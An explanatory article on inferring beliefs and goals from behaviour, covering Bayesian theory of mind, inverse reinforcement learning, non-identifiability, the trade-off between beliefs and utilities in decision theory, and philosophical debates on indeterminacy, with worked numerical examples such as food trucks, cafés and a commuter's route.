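# Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour: why many explanations fit, and what cycle-consistency can settle

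## From mental states to behaviour and back

Inferring beliefs and goals from behaviour means using an agent's actions to work out what it takes to be true and what it wants. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine. Psychologists call the human ability to do this "theory of mind". Economists have a narrower version, revealed preference, which infers what buyers value from what they choose. In machine learning, inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover an agent's goal, in numerical form, from its actions.

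In the simplest case, an explanation of an action is a belief and a goal that together would have produced it. Several explanations usually fit, which is why Wang, Shelim and colleagues (2026) call the inference from behaviour to mental states "generally non-identifiable" in *MetaMind*, a paper on artificial agents that must guess one another's intentions. They propose checking whether each guess regenerates the behaviour it came from, a requirement called cycle-consistency.

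### A student looking for lunch

Ho and Griffiths (2021) distinguish forward models from inverse inference in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, a review for engineers. A forward model uses an agent's beliefs and goals to predict its actions, while inverse inference works back from the actions to the beliefs and goals. Inverse inference normally needs a forward model, because judging whether a desire explains an action requires some idea of what people with that desire do.

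Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, studied a case that shows both directions, from mental states to behaviour and back. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks sometimes come to campus (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but there are only two parking spots. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, finds the Lebanese truck in the far spot, and goes back to the Korean truck.

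Suppose he likes Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and thinks the Mexican truck is probably behind the building. Those preferences and that belief would explain both his detour and his return. Sixteen participants who watched an animation of his path reasoned in the opposite direction, from his behaviour to his mental states. They rated Mexican as his favourite, Korean second and Lebanese last, and judged that he had probably expected to find the Mexican truck. Because that truck never appears in the scene, his preference for Mexican food could not have been inferred from a rule that people want whatever they walk towards.

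### Goals and beliefs in numbers

To make the forward direction precise, researchers usually borrow from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act so as to collect reward. At each moment the world is in some state, the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function expresses a goal in numbers. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as R(s, a, s′), the score for taking action a in state s and ending up in state s′. For the student, a meal at each truck has its own score. Baker and colleagues also subtract a small constant for every step, so a longer walk is worthwhile only if the meal's score is high enough to make up for the extra steps.

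Rewards arrive at different times, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later one counts. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a 10-point lunch three steps away is worth 7.29 points now. With γ = 0.5, it is worth 1.25. A patient student and an impatient one can therefore have the same tastes but go to different trucks.

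A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. Unlike a record of behaviour, it covers situations in which the agent was never observed. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest expected discounted total reward.

All this assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but the student does not. The standard model for his situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), whose *AutoToM* system uses language models to automate inferences of this kind, describe an agent that receives a partial observation of the true state, maintains a belief (a probability for each state the world might be in), and selects an action based on that belief and its goal. The student's belief covers three possibilities for the far spot: Lebanese, Mexican or empty. When he rounds the corner, all the probability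 moves to Lebanese.

The model matches people's judgements much less closely when it leaves out beliefs. Baker and colleagues built a cut-down version in which the agent always knows where the trucks are, and compared both versions with people's ratings across 73 scenarios. For the agent's beliefs, the full model's estimates correlated with people's at 0.78, while the cut-down version's were essentially uncorrelated with them (−0.02). The cut-down version also did worse on desires, which it still represented, with a correlation of 0.72 against the full model's 0.91. These figures measure agreement with human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real beliefs, so a high correlation is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, not about how often they interpret it correctly.

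### Imperfect choice and Bayes' rule

People take wrong turnings. A forward model with no room for mistakes would give a single wasted step a probability of zero, and so would rule out the true explanation for good. The common remedy is the softmax rule, under which an agent chooses better actions more often but never entirely avoids the worse ones. Let Q(a) be the total that the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Then

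P(a) = exp(β·Q(a)) / Σ exp(β·Q(a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer and closer to always taking the best action. If two actions differ in value by one point, the agent takes the better one with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 2.5. (The second figure for β is the one that gave Baker and colleagues the best fit to their participants' ratings in the food-truck experiment.) Skalse and Abate call a policy of this form Boltzmann-rational and treat it as a kind of noisy optimality.

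Once the forward model gives probabilities, Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(belief, goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | belief, goal) × P(belief, goal)

The left side is the posterior, the probability of an explanation after the observer has seen the behaviour. The first factor on the right is the likelihood, which comes from the forward model and is the probability of these actions if the agent had the beliefs and goals in the explanation. The second factor is the prior, the probability of the explanation before the observer saw any behaviour. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product by the sum of the products over all explanations makes the results add up to one.

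To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose an observer starts with three equally plausible explanations of the student's walk, and the forward model assigns probability 0.9 to a move that fits an explanation and 0.1 to one that does not. Going around the building fits a student who hopes to find Mexican or Lebanese food on the other side, and turning back from the Lebanese truck fits one who prefers Mexican or Korean food.

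| Favourite food, and what he expects in the far spot | At the start | After he rounds the building | After he turns back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican; expects the Mexican truck | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Lebanese; expects the Lebanese truck | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Korean; expects an empty spot | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The model of Baker and colleagues does the same in more steps. Its likelihood is a product of separate factors for what the student can see from where he stands, how he then updates his belief, and which action he plans as a result. Its prior is nearly uniform over a grid of possible desires and starting beliefs.

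### When watching longer helps

Bayes' rule returns an answer whether or not the behaviour was informative. Econometricians use the concept of identification to tell these cases apart. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how economists use the term, roughly defines a quantity as identifiable if knowing everything that unlimited data of the available kind could reveal would settle its value. This question comes before estimation, because no method can converge on a quantity that the data do not determine. Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they give the same probability to everything one could observe. A goal is then identifiable if no two explanations with different goals are observationally equivalent.

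Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give a small example in *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics. Suppose the average of some measurement equals μ₁ − μ₂, and we can observe only the measurement. Enough data will determine the difference, say −4, but not the two numbers, because 1 and 5 fit, as do 10 and 14 and infinitely many other pairs. If we also assume that μ₂ is three times μ₁, only 2 and 6 fit. Identifiability therefore depends on what we assume. It can also hold for one feature of an explanation (here the difference) and fail for the rest.

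An observer may be left with several explanations because they have seen too little, and watching longer or more closely then resolves the ambiguity. After the student has rounded the building, the Mexican and Lebanese explanations each have a probability of 0.47, but they predict different next moves, so his next move will distinguish them. Modellers in biology and medicine call such a case structurally identifiable but practically unidentifiable. According to *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, the posterior in such cases stays broad or flat because the data are scarce or noisy.

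More observation does not help when the remaining explanations are observationally equivalent. *Structural and practical identifiability of contrast transport models for DCE-MRI* makes this point about models in medical imaging, where the quality of the data is then irrelevant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) make it about goals. Two reward functions can lead to exactly the same expert behaviour, and no number of demonstrations will then tell them apart. Further observation can only narrow the candidates to the set that fits equally well, which *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) calls the feasible set.

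Explanations can also differ only in their labels, as a distance in miles differs from the same distance in kilometres. In MetaMind a goal is a learned string of numbers, and two agents with the same task may encode it in different strings. Wang and colleagues treat all encodings of one task as equivalent and require only that behaviour distinguish one task from another. Watching an agent for longer would not reveal which encoding it uses, but an observer who wants to know the task does not need to know the encoding. Two explanations differ only in their labels if no change of circumstances would make them predict different behaviour.

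A wrong explanation can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly and then fail when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with an agent on a grid whose edges wrap round. The floor is slippery, so a move to the right is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on the square diagonally above or below that one. Moves in the other directions slip in the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 point for each of the three rightward landings, while a second takes away 1 point for landing directly to the right and gives 2 points for either diagonal. Both average 1 point per rightward move. If both reverse the signs for leftward landings and give nothing for landing straight up or down, they agree on the average score of every action, so no amount of behaviour on that floor can separate them. If the floor dries and moves no longer slip, the first reward function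 sends the agent right and the second sends it left.

Skalse and Abate prove a general version for the standard models of choice in inverse reinforcement learning, including softmax. If the agent chooses as the model assumes, the remaining ambiguity does not prevent us from finding the best policy in the environment where the agent was observed. That guarantee no longer holds if the transition function or the discount factor changes, even slightly. The ambiguity therefore matters to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator wanted or what it will do in a new environment. An engineer who only wants a machine to copy the demonstrator in the same environment may not care, since any explanation that reproduces the behaviour will do.

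These worst-case results do not show that failure is the normal outcome. Skalse and colleagues note that their strong result about changed environments relies on letting the reward depend on the state that follows an action, as it does in the slippery floor example. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* criticises an earlier analysis of this kind for classing a problem as prone to failure whenever the feasible set contains rewards that are not equivalent, without measuring how far apart they are. If the difference is small, the inferred goal may still serve nearly as well as the true one.

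## Why beliefs and goals can be traded against each other

The agent on the slippery floor knew how the floor worked, so only its goal was in doubt. Usually an observer has to guess the agent's beliefs as well, and then a mistake about the belief can hide a mistake about the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, describe Harold, a student who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and thought the library was open, or he may have been almost sure it was closed but needed the book so badly that a small chance was worth the walk. If he arrives after hours with a book due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and be looking for the night drop box.

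### Two cafés

Suppose an agent has to choose between café A and café B without knowing whether either is open. A trip to a closed café is worth 0. One explanation of its choices is that it prefers A (a meal at A is worth 5, a meal at B is worth 4) and thinks each café is open with probability 0.9. Another is that it prefers B (a meal at B is worth 6, a meal at A is worth 5) but thinks A is open with probability 0.9 and B with probability only 0.6.

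| | Likes A better | Likes B better, but doubts that it is open |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of going to A | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 | 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 |
| Expected value of going to B | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 | 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Probability of choosing A on hearing that both are open | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The probabilities come from the softmax rule with β = 1. A different β would change them, but the two entries in the third row would still match, because the explanations agree on the expected values and not just on their order. Even after watching a thousand mornings, the observer therefore couldn't tell which explanation is right if the agent starts each morning with the same beliefs. The observer can distinguish them once the agent learns that both cafés are open, because this removes the doubt that made the second agent less likely to choose B.

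Many more explanations fit the same record. If we hold β and everything about café A fixed, we can infer from the choices only that B's value times its chance of being open is 3.6. A meal at B could be worth 3.6 if the café is certain to be open, or 36 if it is open one morning in ten.

The general version takes one line of algebra. Let p(s) be the probability that the agent gives to state s, and u(s, a) the value to it of taking action a in that state. Pick any other set of probabilities q(s). Then

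Σ p(s)·u(s, a) = Σ q(s)·[p(s)·u(s, a) / q(s)],

where both sums run over the states. The left side is the expected value of a for an agent with beliefs p and values u. The right side is its expected value for an agent with beliefs q and values pu/q. Both agents give every action the same expected value, so they behave alike. The only condition is that q must be positive wherever p is, because otherwise the formula divides by zero.

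When the chance that café B is open is lowered from 0.9 to 0.6, the formula multiplies the value of a meal there by 0.9/0.6, raising it from 4 to 6. The value of finding B closed stays at 0. Café A needs no adjustment, since a meal there is worth the same whether or not B is open. Applying the formula to A anyway would make a meal there worth 7.5 on mornings when B is open and 1.25 on mornings when it is closed. With a 0.6 chance that B is open, these values still average 5, so they still fit the behaviour. The value of a thing sometimes does depend on how something else turns out, although it looks contrived in this case.

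### What a bet reveals

One way to test the agent's belief about whether café B is open is to offer it a choice between two bets. One pays $10 if B is open, and the other pays $10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, where 75 of the 100 balls are red. An agent that thinks B is open with probability 0.9 should take the café bet, and one that thinks the probability is 0.6 should take the urn bet. How much it likes the food at B no longer matters, because the prize is the same in both bets.

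The statistician Leonard Savage built a general theory on this idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that if a person's preferences among bets meet certain conditions, a single set of probabilities and a single scale of utilities for the prizes account for them all. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that the probabilities are unique only relative to the utilities paired with them. Savage's result picks out one set because it uses a utility function in which a prize is worth the same whatever happens. Without that restriction, the algebra above gives endless other pairs of probabilities and utilities that fit the same preferences. Economists call utility "state-dependent" when a prize's value depends on the state of the world in which the person receives it.

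The economist Robert Aumann gave the standard example of such a case in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In Baccelli's version, Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr Smith is a surgeon, so she would like to know what he thinks of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to find out by offering him bets. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and that, if she lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. What his bets reveal depends on how much a dollar would be worth to him if she died.

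Perhaps her death would make him more cautious, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him. With $100 at stake, he would rather bet on some 10% event that can happen only if she survives (expected value 10) than on her death (expected value 5). With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, since the expected values are now 0.9 and 1.5. This violates Savage's fourth condition, which requires that the size of the prize not affect which event a person would rather bet on. If her death would instead make him want to be rid of money, he would violate the third condition, roughly that a prize he prefers in general must also be the one he prefers within any event that matters to him. The betting method fails in both cases, but the theorist can tell that it has.

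Two other reactions to his wife's death could not be detected from Mr Smith's choices. If he would carry on but enjoy everything half as much, his bets meet all of Savage's conditions and match those of a man who gives his wife a two-thirds chance of survival and whose enjoyment would not change. If he would be so devastated that no sum of money mattered, his bets match those of a man who is certain that she will live. Baccelli concludes that even when all the conditions hold, choices support only one firm inference about beliefs, which is that a person who cares what he receives in some event gives that event a probability above zero. No choice among bets establishes that he thinks one event more likely than another. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) gives the same result for a world with two states, where any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits a person's choices, given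 suitable utilities.

Savage answered by describing the prizes more fully. Mr Smith would then be choosing between "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed", which may have different values. Baccelli objects that Savage's theory requires preferences among all assignments of prizes to states, including one that gives Mr Smith "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Savage does not seem to have been fully satisfied either. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, quotes his reply to Aumann, "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

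Some theorists doubt that this ambiguity matters much. They regard state-independent utility as a convention for splitting a product into probability and utility, and think the product is all anyone needs to predict which bets people will take. They are right about predicting those bets, but Mrs Smith wants to know her chances, so she needs her husband's probability by itself. Tsakas gives the example of an investor who asks a property expert about future house prices in order to make her own decision. He proposes eliciting such beliefs through a related event in which the expert has no stake.

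### Fitting beliefs and rewards together

Behaviour over time should be more informative than a single choice, since an agent's beliefs change as it learns while its tastes may stay the same. The café agent revealed its preference when it learned that both cafés were open. A foraging animal receives this kind of information at every step.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, estimate an agent's rewards and its assumptions about the world at the same time. Their method treats the agent as rational but possibly mistaken, so its actions are close to optimal for the world as it imagines it. They tested the method on a simulated forager that moves between two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random in each box, and the box's colour is an unreliable sign of whether it contains food. On a scale where food is worth 1, pressing the button that opens a box has a reward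 of −0.3, a step of travel −0.2, and a rest at the midpoint +0.2. The forager's assumptions are slightly wrong. For example, it assumes that food appears in the first box with probability 0.2 per time step, when the true probability is 0.15. From 5,000 time steps of what the forager saw and did, the method searches for the assumed rates and the rewards that make its actions most probable.

The estimates came close to the true values, and the remaining errors resembled those in the café example. The fitted forager expected food to appear more often, and to vanish less often, than the real one did. That alone would have made it press the button too much, but the fit also gave it a larger penalty for pressing, which largely cancelled the effect. When Wu and colleagues simulated a forager with the fitted values, it chose each action about as often as the original and spent about the same share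 of its time at each place. They attribute the errors to limited data and expect them to shrink with more. If so, longer observation would separate the fitted values from the true ones, which it could not do in the café example because the competing explanations there predict exactly the same behaviour.

The method gets an answer because it fixes several things in advance. It assumes that the forager knows the structure of the task and is wrong only about the numbers in it, that those numbers stay the same during the experiment, and that the forager chooses by the softmax rule. It measures every other reward and cost relative to the value of food. The experimenter also sees everything the forager sees, so the model can work out how each flash of colour should have changed the forager's beliefs. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous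 Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the approach to a virtual-reality task in which an agent steers towards a briefly visible "firefly". They recovered the settings of simulated agents, nearly always within the margin of error. They acknowledge that searching for rewards and dynamics together is "in general, an ill-posed problem", which a sufficiently constrained model can solve, and that the constraints introduce bias. In both studies the simulated agents belonged to the family of models that the method was searching, which may not be true of a real animal.

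Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, hold the goal fixed instead. They study people who misunderstand a system's dynamics, the rules by which actions change its state. For example, a driver who skids on ice may have steered sensibly for a road with more grip. Their algorithm first takes a person's actions in tasks with known rewards and finds the dynamics under which those actions would have been close to optimal. It can then use those believed dynamics to infer what the same person wants in a new task. They say the first stage could in principle also run with unknown rewards, but that in practice this usually makes the right dynamics too difficult to learn.

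Even when the rewards are known, a single task is not enough to identify a person's beliefs. Suppose someone trying to reach a target presses a series of useless buttons. We can always explain this by saying the person believes every button leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to use several tasks with different targets, since the same believed dynamics must then explain the person's behaviour in all of them. The other is a prior that keeps the believed dynamics near the real ones by allowing only outcomes that some action could really have produced. In a simulated grid world, each remedy made the recovered beliefs more accurate, although the prior helped only when the simulated user's beliefs were not too far from the truth. A method that tried to learn rewards and believed dynamics together did better than random guessing but much worse than the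 two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. The players crashed often, and the algorithm inferred that their actions would have suited a slower version of the game. When software translated each player's inputs into actions that would have the intended effect under the real physics, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The researchers take this as support for the beliefs they inferred, and it is some support, but nobody knows what the players' true beliefs were. The assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have helped even a player who understood the physics but had slow reflexes.

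Most research makes the opposite choice and holds beliefs fixed. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. When the rewards are known, as for a tennis player serving, an analyst can try to recover beliefs. Otherwise, analysts usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate, so any remaining ambiguity is only about the reward.

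Knowing the goal does not settle every belief, either. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and wants the best average outcome for its patients. It knows the exact success rates, 60% for treatment 1 and 40% for treatment 0, so it prescribes treatment 1. Suppose the patients also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that the system might be using, both of which fit everything observed so far. In one, treatment 1 now succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 only 20%. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80%, so the system would switch to treatment 0.

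Behaviour narrows the possibilities here, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Given what the observer has seen, the system could believe that the advantage of treatment 1 under the new drug is anything from −40 to +80 percentage points. In other cases the same calculation does exclude some decisions, and this is more likely when the condition the intervention imposes was already common among the cases observed.

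### Is there always a fact to find?

So far we have assumed that the agent has a particular belief and a particular goal, and that the problem is finding out what they are. Philosophers call this underdetermination: there is a fact about what the agent believes and wants, but the evidence is not enough to establish it. A more radical possibility is indeterminacy, in which several explanations are equally good and no further fact makes one of them correct. Economists also disagree about this. Tsakas assumes that people have actual beliefs, which exist whether or not anyone can measure them, but notes that part of the literature rejects this idea and treats a belief as a parameter that has meaning only inside a model of choice.

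W. V. Quine made the best-known case for indeterminacy in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist who has to translate an unfamiliar language by watching its speakers. He argued that two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still give the same sentence different meanings. He thought there need be no fact about which manual is right. Theories in physics also go beyond the evidence for them, but Quine held that the choice between manuals would remain open even if we had settled all of physics.

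In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and related essays, Donald Davidson noticed a similar trade-off between beliefs and meanings. We can tell what people believe from what they say only if we know what their words mean, and we can tell what their words mean only if we know roughly what they believe. Under his principle of charity, the interpreter starts by assuming that speakers are mostly right. This holds belief steady while the interpreter works out meaning, much as Reddy and colleagues hold rewards steady while they work out beliefs. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain but thought it harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. But the two café explanations predict different choices once the agent knows that both cafés are open, so they differ in more than their labels.

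David Lewis was more optimistic. In an essay also called *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asked how the complete physical facts about a man named Karl could fix what Karl believes, wants and means. His requirements for an interpretation included fitting Karl's behaviour and giving Karl beliefs and desires that his life history would make reasonable. Lewis allowed that there might be no clearly best interpretation if none met every requirement perfectly. But if someone showed him two substantially different interpretations that did, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the requirements.

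Daniel Dennett's 1987 book *The Intentional Stance* is named after the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the strategy works reliably and richly enough, the thing has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thought worth having. Bellot and colleagues borrow this idea when they say that a bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. Dennett accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in one person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no deeper fact to settle which was right. But he held that the patterns were real, because someone who ignored them would make worse predictions.

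None of this makes the café case indeterminate, because the agent is already disposed to go to B if it learns that both cafés are open. Quine and Dennett both count such dispositions as evidence, even if nobody ever tells the agent. Mr Smith's case is harder because no bet on the operation distinguishes a man who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died from a man who rates her chances at two thirds. But the two men would probably give her different answers if she asked about her chances. A case is indeterminate only if two different explanations agree about everything the agent would do or say in any circumstances.

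### All the beliefs and goals that fit

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical account inspired by Dennett's intentional stance. It starts from the extreme case in which a theorist knows a system's complete policy, so there is no shortage of data. The theorist wants to find every combination of beliefs and goals under which the policy makes sense.

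At each step the system receives a sensor reading and produces an action, possibly at random. The theorist explains this behaviour by inventing an environment that receives actions and produces sensor readings. At each step this environment also emits a signal, which the system cannot see, for "success" or "no success". McGregor and colleagues call the environment and its signal a teleo-environment. The way the environment responds to actions represents what the system believes about its surroundings, and the success signal represents what the system wants. An attribution is permissible if the system's policy is optimal for it, meaning that no other policy has a better chance of achieving success at least once. The definition ignores the system's real environment, so a permissible belief may be wildly false.

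This is very permissive. Every system has at least one permissible attribution, even if only a trivial one. For instance, if nothing the system does could ever bring success, all policies are equally good. Any deterministic policy (one without randomness) is also the *only* optimal policy for some teleo-environment. To prove this, we can attribute to the system the belief that it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. This works even for a thermostat. A policy with real randomness can never be the only optimal one, because whenever it is optimal, so are the deterministic policies it mixes.

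McGregor and colleagues give a clear example of the trade-off between belief and goal. On its first step, a system either succeeds and enters environment X, which happens nine times in ten, or fails and enters environment Y. Its sensors cannot tell X from Y, and only one success counts. One action would now bring a second success in X, and a different action would bring a first success in Y, so the optimal system always chooses the action that suits Y. We could say that it has become certain that it is in Y, or that it still thinks X nine times as likely but has nothing left to gain there. McGregor and colleagues show that, when nothing limits the system's memory or reasoning, both kinds of description remain available as it continues to act and receive new information. The devastated Mr Smith's behaviour could likewise be explained by saying either that he considers an event impossible or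 that nothing matters to him if it happens.

In decision theories like Savage's, the alternatives to a given explanation are related to it by simple transformations. Here they can be of different kinds, because the theorist may change the imagined world and the goal together. McGregor and colleagues regard this freedom as a strength, since it reflects the idea that an observer chooses to take the intentional stance. But Dennett thought the stance was far more useful for some systems than for others, and they acknowledge that their framework gives no way to judge one permissible attribution better or more natural than another. They doubt that anyone would learn much from attributing to a system the belief that the slightest departure from its actual behaviour means failure, and suspect that taking account of the system's cognitive limits would lead to better attributions.

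## Why different goals and different degrees of rationality look alike

Even if an observer knows exactly what an agent believes, which rules out the trade-off in the café example, the agent's behaviour will still fit many goals. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) were the first to formally state the problem of inferring a reward function from optimal behaviour. They began by describing all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. These always include the function that gives zero reward for everything, since it makes every policy equally good. Another gives one point for each action the agent would take anyway and nothing for the alternatives.

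Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, where the margin is always zero. But the rule is only a convention for picking an answer. Someone who always goes to the same one of two restaurants may like the other nearly as much, in which case the rule would exaggerate the difference.

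### Different rewards, same best actions

The zero reward is easy to dismiss as silly. Potential shaping produces alternatives that are harder to dismiss. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied it for a different purpose: engineers often give a learning machine extra rewards as hints, and need to know which hints leave the best policy unchanged. The safe method is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For each move, we then add the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtract the potential of the state it leaves:

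r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, a commuter can walk from her office to the station directly or through a park. From the park she can go on to the station or return to the office. The trip ends at the station, and her discount factor is 0.9. The potential is 4 at the office, 10 in the park and 0 at the station. In the table, a move's total is its reward plus the discounted rewards of the best moves after it.

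| Move | Reward r | Total under r | Reward r′ | Total under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office to station | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Office to park | 1 | 8.2 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Park to station | 8 | 8 | −2 | −2 |
| Park to office | 0 | 7.38 | −6.4 | −2.62 |

All four rewards have changed, but the best route is still through the park and on to the station. Every total from the office has fallen by 4 and every total from the park by 10, so the differences between her options are the same as before. The softmax rule depends only on those differences, so with β = 1 she sets off through the park with probability 0.90 under either reward function.

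The rewards r and r′ describe quite different wants. Under r she gets little from reaching the park and a lot from the walk beyond it, whereas under r′ she loves reaching the park and dislikes leaving it in either direction.

The subtraction is essential because if we added 10 points for reaching the park and did not take them away when she left, her best plan would be to walk back and forth between the office and the park for ever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged without further assumptions about the environment.

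### All the rewards behind a softmax policy

A softmax agent with zero reward would choose at random, so if we know that an agent follows the softmax rule and it clearly prefers some actions, we can rule the zero reward out. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards remain. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, measured by their entropy. The weight λ on this bonus plays the role of 1/β, and the agent's best policy again has the softmax form. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, every reward function that produces this policy has the form

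f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)·v(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

The first term comes from the observed behaviour. It is zero for an action that the agent is certain to take and becomes more negative as the action becomes rarer. The function v gives the total reward, including the bonus, that the agent can expect from each state onwards. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, so the sum is the expected value of v at the next state. The observer can choose v freely, and each choice gives exactly one reward function that fits. The last two terms are potential shaping, with −v as the potential.

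With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n of the reward function's numbers undetermined, one for each state. For three states and two actions, the policy determines three of the six numbers.

The simplest choice is to set v to zero everywhere, which makes the reward for an action λ times the log of its probability. With λ = 1, the commuter who takes the park route nine times in ten gets a reward of −0.11 for heading to the park and −2.30 for heading straight to the station. Under this explanation, she considers only the next step. Cao and colleagues point out that many methods of inverse reinforcement learning tacitly assume such a short-sighted agent. They see the basic difficulty as separating an action's immediate reward from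 the rewards the agent expects later.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits econometricians with a version of this result from 2002. Econometricians often remove the ambiguity by setting the reward of one action to zero in every state, which supplies the n missing numbers. The answer is then unique, but its accuracy depends on that convention. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to infinitely many states and actions, and notes that the reward can also be anything in situations that the agent has no chance of reaching.

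Cao and colleagues treat λ as known. If it is not, we cannot separate the strength of the agent's preferences from its rationality. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so someone who cares a lot and chooses carelessly behaves the same as someone who cares half as much and chooses twice as precisely. Choices that look random may also be fully rational. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume that people choose perfectly but respond to things the analyst cannot see. For example, the commuter may walk straight to the station on one day in ten because it is raining.

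### Which uses can tolerate the ambiguity

Only some uses of an inferred reward can tolerate the ambiguity, as the slippery floor example showed. Skalse and colleagues define a use as tolerating the ambiguity if every reward function that fits the data would lead to the same result. Skalse and Abate apply this test to softmax agents and to agents that always choose optimally. The table covers the case where the observer has the right model of the agent and has seen its whole policy, including every action that ties for best.

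| Use of the inferred reward | Softmax agent | Optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best policy in the same environment | Safe | Safe |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | Safe | Usually not safe |
| Find the best policy after the transition function or discount factor changes | Not safe | Not safe |

We learn more about an agent's preferences if it sometimes errs than if it never does. If the commuter always goes through the park, we learn only that the direct route is worth less than 8.2 to her. If she takes the direct route one time in ten, and we know that β = 1, we learn that it is worth 2.2 less to her than the park route. The size of this difference matters to an engineer who cannot build the best policy and has to choose between two imperfect ones.

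The last row applies even to the commuter's short walk. Suppose she becomes impatient and her discount factor drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Under r, the park route is now worth 1 + 0.5 × 8 = 5 and the direct route 6, so she walks straight to the station. Under r′, the park route is worth 6 + 0.5 × (−2) = 5 and the direct route 2, so she still goes through the park. The two reward functions now predict different walks, although no amount of observation could distinguish them before her discount factor changed.

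Skalse and Abate also measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies alike. After any change in the transition function or the discount factor, however small, two reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can, in the worst case, be at distance 1. The only exception is that changing the discount factor has no effect in an environment where actions make no difference to what happens next.

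Real applications fall on both sides of this line. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Recommending routes on the same roads mostly requires the first two uses in the table. They also describe economists who estimated Danish households' car preferences when new cars were taxed very heavily, to predict what would happen if the taxes fell. That is the third use, so their prediction depends on their assumptions as well as the behaviour they observed.

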